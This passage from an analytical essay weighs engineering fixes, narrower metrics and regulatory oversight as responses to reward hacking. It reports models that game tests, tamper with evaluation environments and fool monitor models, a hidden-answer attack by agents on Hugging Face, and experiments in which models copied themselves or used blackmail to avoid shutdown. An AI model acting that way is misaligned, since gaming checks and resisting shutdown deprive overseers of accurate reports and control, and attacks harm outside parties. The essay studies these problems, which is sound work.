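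Step 3 is right that nobody can calculate the breaking point beforehand, but people can often recognise a bad answer without a formula for a good one. A developer who collects new judgements during training may notice a decline soon after it begins. That is soon enough if the harm is gradual and reversible, but not if the first clear sign is an agent that nobody can stop.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. To support it, the paper cites controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. It also cites researchers who dispute that agents will inevitably pursue such goals. Someone who finds step 4 convincing has a reason to accept a limit even if it means giving up real improvements.

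Step 5 is hard to apply because developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large a margin to leave, and the paper gives no way to calculate one. Lower capacity is also not always safer, since Gao and colleagues got better results with larger reward models.

### The case for engineering

Both sides could be right about different problems. In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the limits of training on human feedback into fundamental and tractable ones. The division is useful, but a limit fundamental to one training method may not apply to another, such as training against an exact checker.

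The argument for engineering is that the amount of harm depends on things a designer controls: how hard to optimise, which candidates to consider, how strongly to penalise unusual behaviour, and when to collect new judgements. Wang and colleagues call the tendency to exploit flawed proxies "an inevitable consequence" of compressing a complicated objective into a simple score, optimising without constraint and never updating the evaluation. Their review still supports the engineering view, because developers can change all three conditions. Among the methods it covers, detailed scores can replace a single number, a penalty can limit how far the policy moves, and the evaluator can learn alongside the policy.

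Training choices seem to affect how often models hack their rewards. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark of reward hacking by tool-using models in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, had one of 13.9%. They call this comparison suggestive, since it covers one family of models and one set of tasks. It also doesn't show whether a developer could have kept the abilities R1-Zero gained without the increase in hacking.

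Ulurmak and Kurban warn against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Fooling a reward model, passing weak tests, tampering with the test environment and neglecting unmeasured quality have different causes, so they probably need different remedies.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes some of these remedies for a model that learned to write changes to software. Its developers checked each change in a separate environment so that the model could not tamper with the checker. They also removed later versions of the projects, which might have contained the solution. A second model examined every change that passed the tests, and any it classed as a successful hack received no reward. The first two measures remove opportunities to cheat without anyone having to recognise cheating, but the second model is another proxy, which the coding model could in principle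 learn to fool.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the main objection to this approach. It points out that when developers fix one kind of gaming, new kinds tend to appear in areas they weren't monitoring, much as banks find gaps in new financial rules. It takes this as a sign of a structural cause.

The pattern is evidence that fixes don't end gaming, but it doesn't show that they achieve little. Suppose the first exploit lowers true quality by 10 points, its replacement by 4, and the next by 1. Engineers would have removed most of the harm, even though there may always be another exploit. If each new exploit did as much damage as the last, they would have made no progress. A count of exploits can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to measure the damage. Growing abilities complicate the comparison. The paper quotes Lin, a former head of the Qwen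 team, as saying that better tools also "enlarge the attack surface", so damage could increase even while defences improve.

People who make benchmarks face a similar race. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed* is, like Hardt, fairly optimistic, and recalls that when models at about GPT-4's level mastered the easier language tests, people came up with harder ones. But making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it less gameable.

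### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames AI companies' training methods and sees no compelling evidence that capability is the problem. Companies train a whole language model to score well on coding, then on legal work, then on mathematics. He suspects that each round adds an ability but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

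Simple metrics are often harder to game because they measure less, so making a metric harder to game may leave out more of the goal. For example, a program can easily check whether every case cited in a legal brief exists, but a system that pursued only this metric could score perfectly by citing one famous case and writing nothing useful about it.

A narrow task isn't always safe either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had well-defined tasks with a simple measure of success, and restricting their access would have been more effective than giving them a clearer task. This part of Acemoglu's proposal can work without another judge, since an agent with no route to other companies' computers can't attack them, whatever its score rewards. Someone still has to set the boundary, and within it the system that writes legal briefs could still write poor ones that score well.

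In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Gans (2026) comes closest to a general defence of engineering. He argues that a human always chooses the objective in machine learning, so the preferences of people in AI companies shape the models. He objects to the restrictions Acemoglu calls "walls on use" because they would block experimentation or leave it to a few people. He would rather deal with distortions once they appear, as people already do with each other's distortions. Gans admits he is biased, because he thinks such restrictions would rule out his own start-up's product.

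However, choosing an objective does not mean choosing its gaps. Someone at OpenAI chose to score agents on hidden answers, but nobody there chose the attack. Correcting problems afterwards also requires a judge, such as a customer, court or journalist, to notice the harm. People manage one another partly through weak incentives, and their faults usually differ. Copies of a model share the same faults, so a mistake can spread widely before anyone reacts. Later correction also offers no protection against an irreversible disaster, such as the one in Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem.

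### Oversight by inquiry

Gasser and colleagues argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* in August 2026 that better tests are necessary but will keep failing. They call the decay of metrics "structural rather than accidental", because the same competition that drives companies to build AI also shapes the tests. They want oversight bodies to keep checking whether a measure still means what it used to.

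For example, a company that rewards its AI system for user engagement may find that the system promotes divisive content. Instead of only checking whether engagement has risen, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Gasser and colleagues also propose three more specific measures:

- Regulators should look at several separate metrics and not merge them into one score. A hiring system might have one measure for accuracy, another for equal selection rates across groups, and a third for whether its performance holds up over time.
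- Every major evaluation should expire unless somebody shows that it is still valid.
- Some institutions should have the main job of testing the tests.

Keeping metrics separate prevents a high score in one area from hiding a low score in another. But a regulator who has to approve or reject a system must still combine them somehow. If the rule is that a system must meet a threshold on every metric, companies will aim for those thresholds, and a harm that no metric measures will still go unpenalised.

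Expiry dates and reviews shift part of the problem to the reviewers, who need other evidence of safety to judge whether a test still tracks it. The warning signs that Gasser and colleagues suggest are ambiguous. For instance, when all the best models score about the same, developers may have trained them on the test, or the models may have mastered the subject.

Moving the problem can still help. A training program may use a reward millions of times, while a panel that meets once a year gives a developer very little feedback to optimise against. The panel can also ask unexpected questions. This advantage shrinks if a company's right to sell its product depends on the panel, because the company then has a strong reason to study the panel's members and prepare for them. Gasser and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want several evaluators with different incentives, and say that monitoring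 after release may decay like any other instrument.

The closing example, the Hubble Space Telescope, is a weaker analogy because it supports better engineering at least as much as a new kind of oversight. The telescope's main mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns because the instruments that checked it were badly calibrated. Those instruments were wrong from the start and had not become less accurate under optimisation pressure. An independent check could have revealed the error before launch.

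Gasser and colleagues say existing institutions can't yet work the way they propose. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become more sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. Until monitoring improves, reviewers will have little evidence from real use to check the scores against.
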